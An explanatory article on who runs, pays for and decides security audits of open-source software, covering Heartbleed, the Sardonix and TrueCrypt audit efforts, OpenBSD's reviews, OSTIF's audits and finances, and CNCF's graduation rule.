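# Security Audits of Open-Source Software: Who Runs Them, Who Pays, Who Decides, and What Carries Over to Open AI Models

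## What a security audit is, and why open-source projects seldom buy one

In a security audit of open-source software, independent experts examine a project's code and working practices within an agreed scope and write a report. Volunteers, a nonprofit organisation, technology companies, a German public agency and the European Union have tried to arrange such audits, and AI companies now use their own models to search open-source code for flaws. Similar questions about who runs audits, who pays and who decides arise for AI models with publicly downloadable weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves.

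Open-source software comes with a licence that lets anyone read, use, change and share its source code, the text that programmers write. Nearly all commercial programs contain some. The security company Black Duck examined 947 codebases and found open source in 98% of them, according to Digital IT News' *Black Duck 2026 OSSRA Report*. Help Net Security's *Open-source security debt grows across commercial software* reported from the same data that the average codebase had well over a thousand components, many of which had arrived indirectly. A developer picks one library, a bundle of ready-made code, which depends on other libraries, which in turn depend on more. Programmers call these components dependencies, and a flaw in any of them can expose the whole program.

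An open-source project's maintainers decide what goes into the code and must deal with its flaws. The vast majority of projects have fewer than five maintainers, a Black Duck strategist told Help Net Security. Most maintainers earn nothing from the work, according to Tidelift's *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work*, which draws on a 2024 survey of more than 400 maintainers.

### From scope to published report

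An audit starts with scoping, in which the maintainers, the auditors and the funder decide which parts of the project to examine and which kinds of attack to consider. Some projects run to millions of lines of code, far more than the budget can cover. Amir Montazery, who directs the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a nonprofit that manages audits, said at the FOSDEM developers' conference in 2026 that auditors typically have to limit themselves to the riskiest areas. Anyone reading an audit report should therefore check early what the scope left out.

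Next the auditors usually write a threat model, which describes what the system must protect, from whom, and where an attacker could get in. The security firm Trail of Bits wrote one when it audited curl, a data-transfer tool with over 20 billion installations, in September and October 2022. Its engineers used the threat model to decide which components to read and test first, as the firm recounts in *Securing open-source infrastructure with OSTIF*.

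Engineers then review the source code, asking at each point where data enters what happens if the data is not what the programmer expected. They also run fuzzing, which automatically feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs to make it fail. Fuzzing tests far more cases than a person could, but a reader can notice logic errors that never cause a crash. At curl, the auditors reported 14 issues, including two high-severity memory corruption flaws found by fuzzing. Fuzzers that kept running after the review found several more vulnerabilities.

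Auditors record each flaw as a finding and grade it critical, high, medium, low or informational. Many findings are minor. In 2025, ADA Logics, another audit firm, examined five code repositories belonging to Scorecard, a tool for checking projects' security practices. The firm reported two medium findings, five low and two informational, according to OpenSSF, the industry foundation behind the tool.

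The auditors report their findings privately to the maintainers, because publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers most. Serious findings can be reported before the final report. The audit firm 7ASecurity (2026), for example, describes sharing interim findings during the audit. The maintainers then write, test and release fixes, a stage called remediation, and the auditors check them because a hurried fix can be incomplete. Publication comes last. According to Least Authority's *Navigating the Audit Process*, the firm publishes a report only if the client has resolved the critical issues and both sides agree to publication. Waiting for the fixes protects users, but requiring agreement also lets a client withhold an embarrassing report.

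Security audits that OSTIF organized for seven projects in 2024 took 1,865 hours of expert work and cost $472,000, according to OSTIF's *2024 Sovereign Tech Agency Security Audit Impact Report*. That is about 266 hours and $67,000 per project.

### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a library that encrypts connections between computers, including those between web browsers and websites. In April 2014 its developers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw that remains the standard example of how a vulnerability can go unnoticed in widely used code.

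A computer can check that the other end of an encrypted connection is still there by sending a "heartbeat", a short message together with a number giving its length. The other computer sends the same message back. OpenSSL copied the stated number of bytes into its reply without checking that this many had arrived, an error that took a few lines of code to fix. An attacker could send one byte, state a length of 65,535, and receive the byte followed by about 64 kilobytes of whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, which might include passwords or the server's private encryption keys.

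The faulty code entered OpenSSL on 31 December 2011 and reached users with version 1.0.1 on 14 March 2012. Neel Mehta of Google found the flaw on 21 March 2014. The Finnish firm Codenomicon found it independently on 2 April, and OpenSSL released the fix on 7 April, almost 25 months after the flaw shipped. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014) estimates that between 24% and 55% of popular encrypted websites had been open to attack. The paper found no evidence of attacks before the flaw was disclosed, but attempts began less than a day afterwards.

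Google's engineers found Heartbleed by reviewing source code and Codenomicon's found it by fuzzing, according to Wheeler (2014), in *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed*. Both methods are ordinary parts of an audit, and OpenSSL had never had one, as Steve Marquess, who raised money for the project, said in a press article that Portside reposted. An audit that covered the heartbeat code would have had a fair chance of catching the flaw. It might still have missed it, since OpenSSL's own team had reviewed that code before accepting it and academic researchers had been studying the library for years.

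### Scans, certificates and bounties

Projects have cheaper ways to look for flaws, or to reassure their users, and people sometimes confuse these with audits.

An automated scan runs a tool over the code and lists suspicious patterns. Anyone can repeat it daily at little cost. Regehr, in *Heartbleed and Static Analysis*, went through some of the 151 defects that Coverity, a respected scanner, listed for OpenSSL. Heartbleed was not among them. He then switched off some of the library's unusual memory handling, which might have confused the tool, and Coverity listed 173 new defects, but still not Heartbleed. Wheeler attributes such failures to the complexity of OpenSSL's code and to most scanners' reliance on rules of thumb, which let them finish in reasonable time but do not guarantee that they find every flaw, even of a single kind. A free tool called CQual++ did detect Heartbleed, but only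 when somebody at a government laboratory tried it after the flaw had been disclosed. A clean scan means only that nothing in the code matched that tool's rules. Tests that run the program cannot cover every possible input either. Wheeler calculates that doing so for a program that merely adds two 64-bit numbers would take 13.5 sextillion years.

Certification checks whether a project meets a list of requirements. Heartbleed led to one such certificate, a best-practices badge with 66 criteria, such as having a process for reporting vulnerabilities. According to Walden (2020), in *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project*, OpenSSL met 62% of the requirements before its reforms and earned the badge in February 2016. The badge describes how people work and doesn't show whether the code currently has vulnerabilities. Walden still thinks it may be a better guide to security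 than the number of known flaws, because a short list may only mean that nobody has looked. Other certificates deserve less credit. OpenSSL went through a series of US government validations of its cryptography, and Marquess wrote, in an essay that Zeus News reprinted, that they did "nothing to improve the overall quality of OpenSSL itself". His foundation earned money from that work, which makes his complaint easier to believe.

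A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report. The platform huntr at one time took reports on any open-source project, according to *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve Bug Bounty Reports* (2024). A bounty stays open after an audit ends, and it draws on more people. But the hunters choose where to look, and nobody is responsible for covering the dull or difficult parts, so a year with few reports may mean that the code is sound or that hunters lost interest in it. Maintainers also have to triage the reports, checking whether each one is real, new and serious, and AI tools that produce reports in bulk have added to that work.

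An audit produces a record of the flaws its reviewers found, though it cannot show that no flaws remain. The record states who the reviewers were, which parts of which version they examined, what methods they used, and, if the contract paid for checking this, whether the flaws were fixed.

### Why nobody pays

Economists call something a public good when everyone can benefit from it whether or not they helped to pay. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* treats the reliability of computer systems as a public good. If reliability depends on voluntary effort, people tend to leave the work to others, and everyone ends up with too little of it.

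Suppose 1,000 companies use a small library, and an audit of it costs $70,000. The audit would reduce the chance that attackers find and exploit a serious flaw in the library over the next few years from 3% to 1%. A successful attack would cost each company $20,000, so the audit is worth 2% of that, or $400, to each company and $400,000 in total, nearly six times its price. Yet a company that bought the audit alone would spend $70,000 to gain $400. If all 1,000 companies split the bill, each would pay $70, for a net gain of $330. But a company that didn't contribute would gain the full $400 if the others covered its share. Each company therefore has a reason not to contribute, and if too many don't, the audit won't be funded.

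Splitting the bill would be harder for real users than for the invented companies, which know the odds and could in principle find each other. Users of a real library don't have to register with anyone, so a maintainer who wanted to charge 1,000 of them $70 each would not know where to send the bills.

On the same numbers, paying the whole price alone would make sense only for a company that stood to lose at least $3.5 million. Some technology companies have far more than that at stake, which may be why Google had people reading OpenSSL's code. Even so, Google put its own interest first. It patched its servers on the day it discovered the Heartbleed bug and told OpenSSL's core team eleven days later, according to a timeline compiled by Durumeric and colleagues.

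OpenSSL's finances before Heartbleed look much like those in the example. Marquess's essay, as reprinted by Zeus News, puts outright donations at about $2,000 a year. ACM Queue estimated that this would pay for about 20 hours of a good programmer's time, for more than half a million lines of code. At the foundation's own rate of $250 an hour, it would pay for eight. Companies paid for support or for features they wanted, but their contracts very rarely funded code review or general upkeep. The project also lacked labor. Marquess had about $100,000 in signed contracts that nobody on the team had time to carry out. He and Wheeler count one person working on OpenSSL full-time, while Walden counts none.

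Writers on the subject often call this a tragedy of the commons. *An Overview of Cyber Security Funding for Open Source Software* (Ruohonen, Choudhary and Alami, 2024) uses the term but notes that scholars contest it. The term fits loosely at best, because grazing can use up a shared pasture, while copying a library leaves it intact and the resource that runs out is the maintainers' time.

That is why a donor's offer to pay is not enough. Montazery points out that many maintainers have no company or bank account through which to buy an audit, and somebody must still find audit firms, compare their proposals, sign a contract and handle the invoices. A company that pays for an audit of its own software can also tell its programmers to fix what the auditors find. A donor can't require that of volunteers, for whom an audit report is partly a list of extra work. The Linux Foundation's *Open source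 maintainers* cites a survey in which 59% of maintainers had considered quitting.

### Seven questions

A body that wants to get open-source code audited has to find an answer to all of this, and the existing ones have found rather different answers. Seven questions bring the differences out:

1. Who founded the body, and in response to what?
2. Who pays?
3. Who chooses the projects, and by what measure of criticality, the harm that would follow if a project failed?
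4. Who audits, and how independent are they of the project and the funder?
5. What do they publish?
6. Who fixes the flaws, and does anyone pay for that work?
7. Does anyone come back later to audit the project again?

Whether auditing is systematic, rather than just frequent, depends on re-audits. A re-audit is a fresh examination of a project that has changed, and is more than a check that the maintainers fixed the earlier findings. Even a flawless audit of OpenSSL in the autumn of 2011 would not have prevented Heartbleed, because the flaw entered the code that December. The Core Infrastructure Initiative, a fund that the Linux Foundation started in response to Heartbleed, paid for an audit of OpenSSL 1.1.0 in 2016. By the release of version 1.1.1 two years later, the code had grown by about 15%, according to Walden's figures. A second audit, which concentrated on new and changed parts,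 found two flaws that attackers could have used to knock servers offline, and the developers fixed them before the release.

However, a funder who can pay for only one audit might do more good at a neglected project that has never had one than at a project that has. Of the 91 OpenSSL vulnerabilities that came to light between 2014 and 2016, only five were in code written after Heartbleed. Fuzzers that auditors leave running also find some of the bugs a re-audit would. In all sixteen OpenSSL vulnerability reports that give the discovery technique, it was fuzzing.

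How often auditors should return is an open question. OSTIF's *50th audit milestone* describes security as a process of engagements "performed over and over", but calls a programme of continuous audits across open source "currently a dream". OSTIF has asked for research into the long-term effects of audits. Until that research is done, choosing whether to return after one year or five is largely guesswork.

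## Volunteers and donations: Sardonix and the TrueCrypt audit

Programmers tried to organise audits of open-source code long before Heartbleed. In the summer of 1998, Linux enthusiasts founded the Linux Security Audit Project, a mailing list for volunteers who would systematically audit the programs that usually come with Linux. Four years later, the computer scientist Crispin Cowan complained in *Sardonix Security Auditing Portal* (2002) that the list had become a pleasant place to discuss security but its members no longer audited much. In a reply under the same title, Robertson (2002) suggested that the project had never taught beginners how to audit.

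### Sardonix

Cowan worked for WireX Communications, a company that sold a security-hardened version of Linux. His remedy was Sardonix, a website that would record who had audited which open-source programs and what they had found. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, awarded the project a two-year grant in July 2001. At the launch, The Register reported that Cowan hoped companies would pay for the site after the grant ended.

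A volunteer would pick a program from a list of unaudited code, read it, notify the maintainers of any flaws and submit the results through a web form. Auditors could use a pseudonym, but they needed a cryptographic key to prove that all their submissions came from the same person. Sardonix would score both auditors and programs. An auditor's score rose with the amount of code audited and fell if somebody later found bugs in code they had declared clean. A program's score depended on who had audited it.

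Suppose Alice audits a 10,000-line mail program and reports no security holes. Her score rises, and users have some reason to trust the program. If Bob audits the same code a year later and finds two holes, Alice loses points, and every other program she has vouched for looks a little less safe. Cowan expected people to work for these points as they did for "karma" on Slashdot, a technology news site whose readers rated each other's comments. He also expected them to game the scoring formula, and he asked the security community to help design it.

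Sardonix's rankings were supposed to attract auditors, but the site needed many auditors before the rankings were useful, because one auditor's score meant little until another had checked the work. No scoring formula could have solved this problem.

Hundreds of people joined the mailing list, but Cowan (2003), in *Security researchers organization*, told other researchers that most of the audits came from David Wagner's students at Berkeley, where Wagner had set the task as a class assignment. Poulsen (2004) reported in *DARPA-funded Linux security hub withers* that a handful of Wagner's graduate students had done all the audits on the site, though plenty of people had sent Cowan opinions on how the ranking should work. The DARPA money had run out about nine months before Poulsen's article, and Cowan was ready to give up.

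Cowan blamed Sardonix's failure on the way security researchers earned recognition. On Bugtraq, a mailing list where many of them announced discoveries, a researcher could gain "a modest amount of fame" by finding one clever hole. Sardonix asked them to read a whole program, perhaps find nothing, and wait for its users to appreciate the work. SecurityFocus' *Why Sardonix Failed* argued that people audited software for their employers or their own use, and that some kept their findings secret because they valued a way into a famous system more than praise. It also accused the project of failing to advertise. eWEEK's *IT Buyers Demand Freedom of Choice* (2004) dismissed "contrived auditing games" and argued that people's desire for better code drives open source.

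Poor publicity can't explain much, since hundreds of people signed up for Sardonix. The other explanations are compatible with each other, and the students' audits support them, because the only sizable group that did the work had a teacher who required it.

In 2006, Cowan still wanted something like Sardonix. Researchers who examine a program and find nothing wrong rarely announce it, and Cowan wrote that "we still need some way to record" such audits, in a message quoted in *On product vulnerability history and vulnerability complexity* (Cavalier, 2006). Cavalier proposed that auditors publish digital signatures of the code they had checked, but called the idea half-baked.

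### Donations for TrueCrypt

TrueCrypt was a free disk encryption program whose developers had kept their identities secret for about ten years. After news reports in September 2013 revealed that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had been working to undermine encryption software, Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, and the researcher Kenneth White started a campaign to have TrueCrypt audited.

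Green gave the reasons for the audit in *Truecrypt report*, a post on his blog Cryptography Engineering. Many people trusted TrueCrypt with sensitive information, and nobody knew who had written it. Most Windows users also downloaded a ready-made program, which might not match the published source code. An earlier review had noticed that the Windows version filled the last 65,024 bytes of each encrypted volume's header with random values, while the Linux version filled them with encrypted zeros. The source code contained no back door there, but if the developers had built the Windows download from different code, those bytes could have hidden a second copy of the encryption keys, locked with somebody else's password.

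Cryptography Engineering's *An update on Truecrypt* (2013) reports that 1,434 donors from more than 90 countries had given $62,104 and 32.6 bitcoin by 20 December 2013. Krebs on Security's *True Goodbye* (2014) put the total at more than $70,000, about the average price of the seven audits that OSTIF organised in 2024. The dollar donations alone average about $43 per donor, so in this case a large group of strangers shared the cost of a public good.

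The Open Technology Fund, which the US government finances, donated a substantial amount of the auditors' time. Several readers of Green's blog objected to the choice of an American audit firm because they suspected American agencies of tampering with the software. Green and White set up a nonprofit, the Open Crypto Audit Project (OCAP), with a technical advisory board to oversee the spending. Green hoped that it would "find a purpose beyond this Truecrypt audit", and one donor hoped in a comment that it would do such work continually. In Threatpost's *One TrueCrypt Audit Grows, Another Gives Encryption Tool an Initial OK*, Green said that TrueCrypt's developers had written to say they were happy about the audit, provided that it was a serious effort.

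### Two phases and a withdrawal

OCAP hired the security firm iSEC Partners for the first phase. Two of its engineers examined the bootloader, which starts before Windows and asks for the password, and the Windows driver, which runs with the operating system's full privileges. Junestam and Guigo (2014), in *Open Crypto Audit Project TrueCrypt Security Assessment*, reported eleven findings, none of high severity, and no sign of a back door. One medium-severity finding was that TrueCrypt turned a password into a key by repeating a calculation only 1,000 or 2,000 times, too few to slow down an attacker guessing passwords against a copy of the disk. The engineers also judged the code to be below the expected standard, and the build instructions required a compiler from 1993.

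OCAP published the report on 14 April 2014. About six weeks later, TrueCrypt's website began redirecting visitors to a page warning that the program "may contain unfixed security issues" and advising Windows users to switch to Microsoft's BitLocker. Some people suspected a hoax, but the last release was signed with the developers' usual key. The developers said they were quitting because Microsoft had ended support for Windows XP. Green told Krebs on Security he was a little worried that the audit had made them quit. However, their last message to him said they were looking forward to the second phase, according to Tom's Guide's *TrueCrypt Encryption Software Shut Down, May Be Compromised*.

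OCAP now had $30,000 to spend on a program without maintainers. It had planned for volunteers led by the security researcher Thomas Ptacek to review the cryptography, but people began to question whether that was still worth the time. New projects, called forks, were already building on copies of TrueCrypt's code, and some people thought the money should go to them. But donors had paid for an audit of TrueCrypt. OCAP chose to audit TrueCrypt 7.1a, the version the forks had started from, so that the results would be useful to both the donors and the forks. It hired a cryptography team at NCC Group, which iSEC had become part of, and accepted a flexible start date in return for a lower price. The team finished in March 2015, well after Green's original target of summer 2014.

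The more serious of its two high-severity findings concerned the random numbers from which TrueCrypt made its encryption keys. On some Windows machines, such as those with certain company policies, TrueCrypt could fail to reach Windows' random number generator and would then use weaker sources without warning. Green thought these were probably good enough, but Balducci, Devlin and Ritter (2015), in *Open Crypto Audit Project TrueCrypt Cryptographic Review*, called them insecure and recommended that the program stop with an error. The other high-severity finding was that an attacker who could run code on the same machine might work out a key by timing the encryption. The reviewers found no significant flaw in the ordinary steps of creating and using an encrypted volume.

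| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | iSEC Partners | NCC Group |
| Completed | February 2014 | March 2015 |
| Scope | Bootloader and Windows driver | Main cryptographic code |
| High | 0 | 2 |
| Medium | 4 | 0 |
| Low | 4 | 1 |
| Informational | 3 | 0 |
| Undetermined | 0 | 1 |

Neither phase covered hidden volumes, a feature for concealing that encrypted data exists at all.

### Who inherited the findings

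With TrueCrypt's developers gone, acting on the findings fell to the forks, chiefly VeraCrypt and CipherShed. Balducci and colleagues addressed their advice to any project working with the code. OCAP could not make the forks follow it, and TrueCrypt's unusual licence left it unclear whether the forks were allowed to reuse the code.

The forks also inherited at least one serious flaw that the auditors had missed. Before opening an encrypted volume under a drive letter, TrueCrypt's driver checked whether the letter was free by trying to open whatever already had that name. If the attempt failed for any reason, the driver treated the letter as free. Forshaw (2015), a researcher at Google, showed that a user with an ordinary account could make the attempt fail by putting the wrong kind of object under that name. After a few more steps, the user could replace the C: drive with their own volume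 and from there take over the machine. The flaw did not expose encrypted data on a computer that was switched off.

The flaw was within the scope of the first phase, which covered this driver and expressly included ways for a local user to gain the system's full privileges. Forshaw thought the auditors might have missed it because it depended on a poorly documented part of Windows, and because most drivers contain similar code that is harmless. He also wrote, in a message that Threatpost's *VeraCrypt Patched* reproduced, that his bugs weren't back doors but showed that someone could sneak one past an audit. This is more troubling because the donors had mainly wanted to know about back doors.

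VeraCrypt fixed the flaw in version 1.15, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2015-7358*. Others built on OCAP's work. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security commissioned its own study of TrueCrypt, and Baluda, Fuchs and colleagues consulted the first-phase auditors for it. OSTIF later arranged an audit of VeraCrypt.

OCAP did not become the standing auditor that Green hoped for. The latest news on its website is from April 2015 and announces the end of the TrueCrypt analysis. One campaign isn't enough to show that donors would refuse to pay again, especially since TrueCrypt's withdrawal removed the obvious reason to ask them. But the campaign had a well-known program, mysterious authors and a spying scandal in the news, which are advantages few others could count on. In the same period, OpenSSL was receiving very little in donations, although it protected far more people, most of whom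 had never heard of it. Donors choose programs that they know and worry about, so their choices are a poor guide to how critical a program is.

### OpenBSD's continuous audit

OpenBSD, a free operating system whose example inspired the Linux mailing list of 1998, offers the best evidence that volunteers can audit regularly. By OpenBSD's own account, a team of six to twelve has been auditing the system since the summer of 1996. They go through every critical component file by file and fix ordinary bugs as well as obvious security holes, since a bug that looks harmless may prove exploitable years later. The auditors belong to the project, so they don't need to persuade a stranger to fix what they find. They typically write and release a security fix in about an hour.

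In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter followed OpenBSD through fifteen versions over seven and a half years, beginning in 1998, and found strong statistical evidence that the rate of reported vulnerabilities fell. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the study to 2020 and found that both OpenBSD and the web browser Firefox had become more secure, although newer developers did not necessarily write safer code. Some of OpenBSD's improvement may therefore come from the ordinary repair of ageing code, which happens in any well-maintained project.

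The audit also missed many vulnerabilities. In Ozment and Schechter's study, 62% of the reported vulnerabilities were already present in the first version they examined, which came out about two years after the auditing began. Code from that version still made up 61% of the system at the end, so its share of the flaws was roughly proportional to its size, though people had also had longer to find them. *Development practises*, on the critical website isopenbsdsecu.re, lists simple mistakes that OpenBSD's developers fixed only in 2016 and 2017 and argues that automated tools should have caught them. ai × security's *OpenBSD ftpd* (2026) mentions a 27-year-old flaw that an AI model found in 2026.

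OpenBSD's reviewers are not independent of the project, so their work is not a security audit in the strict sense, and a sceptical user has to take their word for its quality. Their approach would also be hard to copy, because OpenBSD's developers maintain the core of their system together and can change any part of it. Linux distributions gather programs from many separate projects, and the volunteers Cowan hoped to recruit would have been reading other people's code without the power to change it.

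## The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund: a nonprofit that manages audits

The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a small Chicago nonprofit, has arranged paid audits of one project after another since 2016. Earlier, Sardonix never paid its reviewers, and the TrueCrypt campaign paid for the audit of a single program. OSTIF takes money from companies, foundations and governments, hires security firms to examine the code, and manages each audit from the first scoping talks to the published report.

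According to OSTIF, Derek Zimmer had the idea for the nonprofit after Heartbleed. In 2015 he was working at VikingVPN, a privacy company he had co-founded, and he ran OSTIF on nights and weekends until he asked his friend Amir Montazery to join him. Montazery had worked in auditing at the Federal Reserve.

Their first plan was to use companies' donations to fund bug bounties. In OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2025), Zimmer explained why they dropped it. Projects without security staff were overwhelmed by worthless reports, and some bounty hunters tried to collect on a single library's flaw from every project that used the library. OSTIF began to hire professionals instead.

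One of its first audits was of VeraCrypt, a fork of TrueCrypt. Two engineers from the French firm Quarkslab spent 32 working days on version 1.18 in August and September 2016. OCAP's auditors had already examined TrueCrypt 7.1a, so Quarkslab concentrated on what VeraCrypt's developers had added since. OSTIF's *The VeraCrypt Audit Results* lists 8 critical vulnerabilities, 3 medium ones and 15 lesser concerns. One critical flaw, in the cryptography, was new in version 1.18, so no earlier audit could have caught it. The developers released version 1.19 alongside the report. It fixed most of the serious flaws, but they left some others unfixed because the fixes would have been too complex.

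OSTIF managed three or four audits a year until 2022, when it managed 24 and the founders went full-time. Its income rose from $116,284 in 2020 to $2,725,898 in 2025, according to the tax filings in Civic Intelligence's *Open Source Technology Improvement Fund Inc*. It now has an advisory council from the security community and a staff of four, the founders plus Helen Woeste and Tom Welter. Because it is a registered charity, donations from Americans are tax-deductible. It can also hold money for projects that have no bank account.

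### Between funder and project

David Wheeler, who oversaw some of these audits for the Linux Foundation, described the funder's side of the process in a 2021 post for the foundation. He and OSTIF first agreed on the scope. OSTIF then invited qualified firms to bid, and he and OSTIF picked the winner together. They did not always pick the cheapest bid, because, he wrote, "we want good work, not a box-check".

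OSTIF scores bids partly on how well a firm's people know the kind of code being audited. For an audit of OpenSSL, it found a cryptographer from one of the finalist teams in the competition to design SHA-3, a US standard for cryptographic hashing. OSTIF treats a vague or formulaic proposal as a sign that the firm isn't much interested in the project, and it has found that interested engineers follow up leads that others would drop.

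Competition also lowers the price. OSTIF gives the example of the Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source projects and had $150,000 to spend on audits. A firm that received no guidance on scope quoted $143,000 to audit one project. After OSTIF set the scope and obtained a discount, that audit cost $71,000, and the budget covered three projects. However, some of the saving probably came from examining less code, and OSTIF doesn't say how much.

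During the audit, OSTIF mediates when auditors and maintainers disagree about how severe a flaw is. For example, a maintainer may think that a flaw matters only to users who ignore the manual, while the auditor knows that many users ignore it. The auditors revise the report until everyone accepts it. Many security researchers publish a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a fix is ready, but Zimmer also said on the podcast that OSTIF would wait longer if a design flaw required a big rewrite.

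The maintainers remain responsible for making the fixes, though the auditors suggest how and sometimes help. OSTIF says it has paid "thousands of dollars" to eligible maintainers who took part in security work, a small amount compared with what it pays auditors. In its audits for OSTIF, Trail of Bits checks the fixes only "where contracted".

OSTIF always publishes the full report, with a summary that takes about ten minutes to read. This is stricter than Least Authority's policy, which lets a client refuse publication.

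### Bitcoin Core from start to finish

Bitcoin Core is the main program that computers on the Bitcoin network use to check transactions and pass them on. Its first version came out in 2009, and until 2025 no outside firm had audited it. Brink, an organisation that supports Bitcoin developers, paid for an audit out of its donations (Brink, 2025). It wanted the auditors to look for vulnerabilities and improve the project's tests, and said it was not seeking a "stamp of approval". Chaincode Labs, which also funds Bitcoin developers, lent an engineer. OSTIF's annual report lists Chaincode as a second funder, but Brink and Quarkslab mention only Brink's money.

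OSTIF coordinated the audit and engaged Quarkslab. The code was too large to examine in full, so Brink and Quarkslab agreed to focus on the networking layer, where each computer accepts messages from unknown computers. The auditors would then follow the data into the code that holds the pool of transactions awaiting confirmation, manages the chain of blocks, and decides which blocks are valid. The agreed scope did not include Bitcoin Core's wallet.

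Before the review began, two Quarkslab engineers spent a week in Brink's London office, where developers explained the code to them. Montazery said on the podcast that a similar meeting in another audit had helped the auditors find more significant flaws.

Three engineers then spent 100 working days between May and September 2025, divided equally among three methods. They read code, especially where several parts of the program run at once and share data. They ran the program with testing tools the project already used. They also tried kinds of fuzzing that nobody had used much on Bitcoin Core.

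They reported two low-severity findings and thirteen informational ones, none of which counted as a vulnerability under Bitcoin Core's own rules. They also wrote new fuzzing harnesses, small programs that feed a fuzzer's inputs into a chosen part of the code. Some test a case the project's fuzzers had not covered, in which the network drops its most recent blocks in favour of a competing branch. OSTIF (2025), Brink and Quarkslab announced the results on 19 November 2025, and the full report is public. Since there were no serious flaws to fix, the maintainers' main remaining task was to review the new tests and decide which to adopt.

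Brink took the results as confirmation that Bitcoin Core is "exceptionally well-tested", which is a fair reading for the parts that Quarkslab examined. But Brink, which pays some of Bitcoin Core's developers, also helped set the audit's scope and supplied an engineer to assist the auditors. Their knowledge surely saved time, but their involvement gave people close to the code a say in what the auditors examined. Quarkslab thought that Fuzzamoto, a fuzzing tool Brink was developing, was the most likely way to find deeper bugs. According to a footnote, the audit's scope explicitly excluded it. Brink has said that outside firms "may again be valuable", particularly for new components, but it has not announced a second audit.

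### What the money bought in 2025

OSTIF's *2025 Annual Report* counts 24 published audits and 49 projects that benefited from direct review. Eight firms did the auditing, ten bodies paid, and the total was $2.8 million. The auditors reported 231 findings with security impact:

| Severity | Findings | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Critical or high | 16 | 100% |
| Medium | 34 | 100% |
| Low or informational | 181 | 80% |

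These shares imply that maintainers fixed about 195 of the 231 findings, or 84%. But OSTIF's post announcing the report put the overall figure at over 98%, which would leave fewer than five findings unfixed instead of about 36. The two counts may date from different months. In both counts, maintainers fixed every finding of medium severity or above, which matters far more than the overall rate, and a maintainer may have good reasons to leave an informational finding alone.

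Dividing $2.8 million by 231 gives about $12,100 per finding. It is tempting to use this as a measure of value, but the result depends mostly on which findings one counts and which projects one audits. The same calculation for critical and high findings only, with figures that OSTIF has published for two of its programmes, shows how unstable it is:

| Audits | Cost | Critical or high findings | Cost per finding |
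|---|---|---|---|
| Three for the Eclipse Foundation | $150,000 | 18 | $8,300 |
| Ten for Amazon Web Services, 2022–2023 | $740,000 | 19 | $39,000 |
| All of OSTIF's work in 2025 | $2,800,000 | 16 | $175,000 |

OSTIF's work in 2025 appears to have been about twenty times worse value than its work for Eclipse, probably because the Eclipse projects had more serious flaws to find. The figure for 2025 may also include money for audits that OSTIF had not yet published, since 25 engagements were under way in January 2026.

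A funder who tried to minimise the cost per finding would choose badly written programs over important ones and would never pay for an audit like Bitcoin Core's. Auditors would have a reason to split one flaw into three. The measure also leaves out the value of a fuzzer that catches a bug two years later, or of a design change that rules out a class of bugs. A funder wants to know how much the audit reduced the expected harm from attacks. That requires estimates of how likely an attacker was to find each flaw and how much an attack would have harmed users, and the annual report has neither.

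### Thirteen per cent or twenty-five

The annual report also divides the $2.8 million into 13% for OSTIF's overhead and 87% for "auditing and administration". The tax filing for the same year shows a different split. OSTIF received $2,725,898 and spent $2,368,397, of which $1,772,025 went to audit programmes and related research and $596,372, or 25%, went to management.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
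| Income | $1,683,449 | $2,725,898 |
| Audit programmes and research | $1,317,993 | $1,772,025 |
| Management | $555,330 | $596,372 |
| Management as a share of spending | 30% | 25% |

Most of the gap probably comes from how OSTIF classifies staff pay. The tax filing counts all salaries as management, while the 87% in the annual report includes the scoping, team selection and mediation done by OSTIF's own employees. Funders hire an audit manager to do this work, so it would be unfair to call all staff pay overhead. But a donor who reads "87%" might well assume that auditors get 87 cents of each dollar. In 2025 they got at most 75 cents of each dollar OSTIF spent, or 65 cents of each dollar it received.

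OSTIF doesn't explain how it arrived at 13%. That percentage would come to $364,000, which is close to the two founders' combined pay of $361,980. But it is also close to the $357,501 OSTIF had left over at the end of the year, so the match with the founders' pay may be a coincidence.

### Audits as a condition of promotion

OSTIF's steadiest work comes from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), a branch of the Linux Foundation. CNCF hosts projects for running software in data centres, the best known being Kubernetes. New projects start in its "sandbox", move up to "incubating" as they gain users, and become "graduated" once CNCF considers them mature enough for cautious companies to adopt. *When Policy meets Execution* (Montazery, 2022) reports that a project can't graduate until it has completed an independent security audit and published the results. CNCF pays for the audits.

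CNCF started its audits in 2018 (CNCF, 2019), three years before it brought in OSTIF. One engineer told Montazery that a project had waited almost two years for a review, which then "happened in a couple of months" after OSTIF took over. CNCF reported that, by the end of 2024, thirteen projects had graduated after an OSTIF audit. OSTIF's *2025 CNCF Managed Audit Program Report* (2026) puts CNCF's total investment at more than $3 million. In 2024 and 2025, audits of twelve projects led to fixes for over 40 findings of medium severity or higher.

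The audit of Cortex is typical. Cortex stores monitoring data for many customers on shared machines. In early spring 2026, two Quarkslab auditors studied an existing threat model, discussed it with the maintainers, and then read and tested the code. They concentrated on how Cortex keeps customers' data separate. They reported six findings of medium severity and one of low severity, and all seven now have verified fixes, according to CNCF's account of the audit.

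Maintainers who want their project to graduate have a reason to cooperate with the auditors and fix what they find, because companies look for the graduated label. The rule also determines which projects get audited, so nobody has to rank them by criticality. But it selects only CNCF projects whose maintainers seek graduation, so it misses a small, widely used library whose only maintainer has never heard of CNCF.

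The incentive also disappears once a project has graduated. Under CNCF's guide for reviewers, they examine a project when it applies to move up a level, and a graduated project has no higher level to apply for. The graduation rule therefore produces one audit per project, and any later audit depends on somebody deciding to pay for it.

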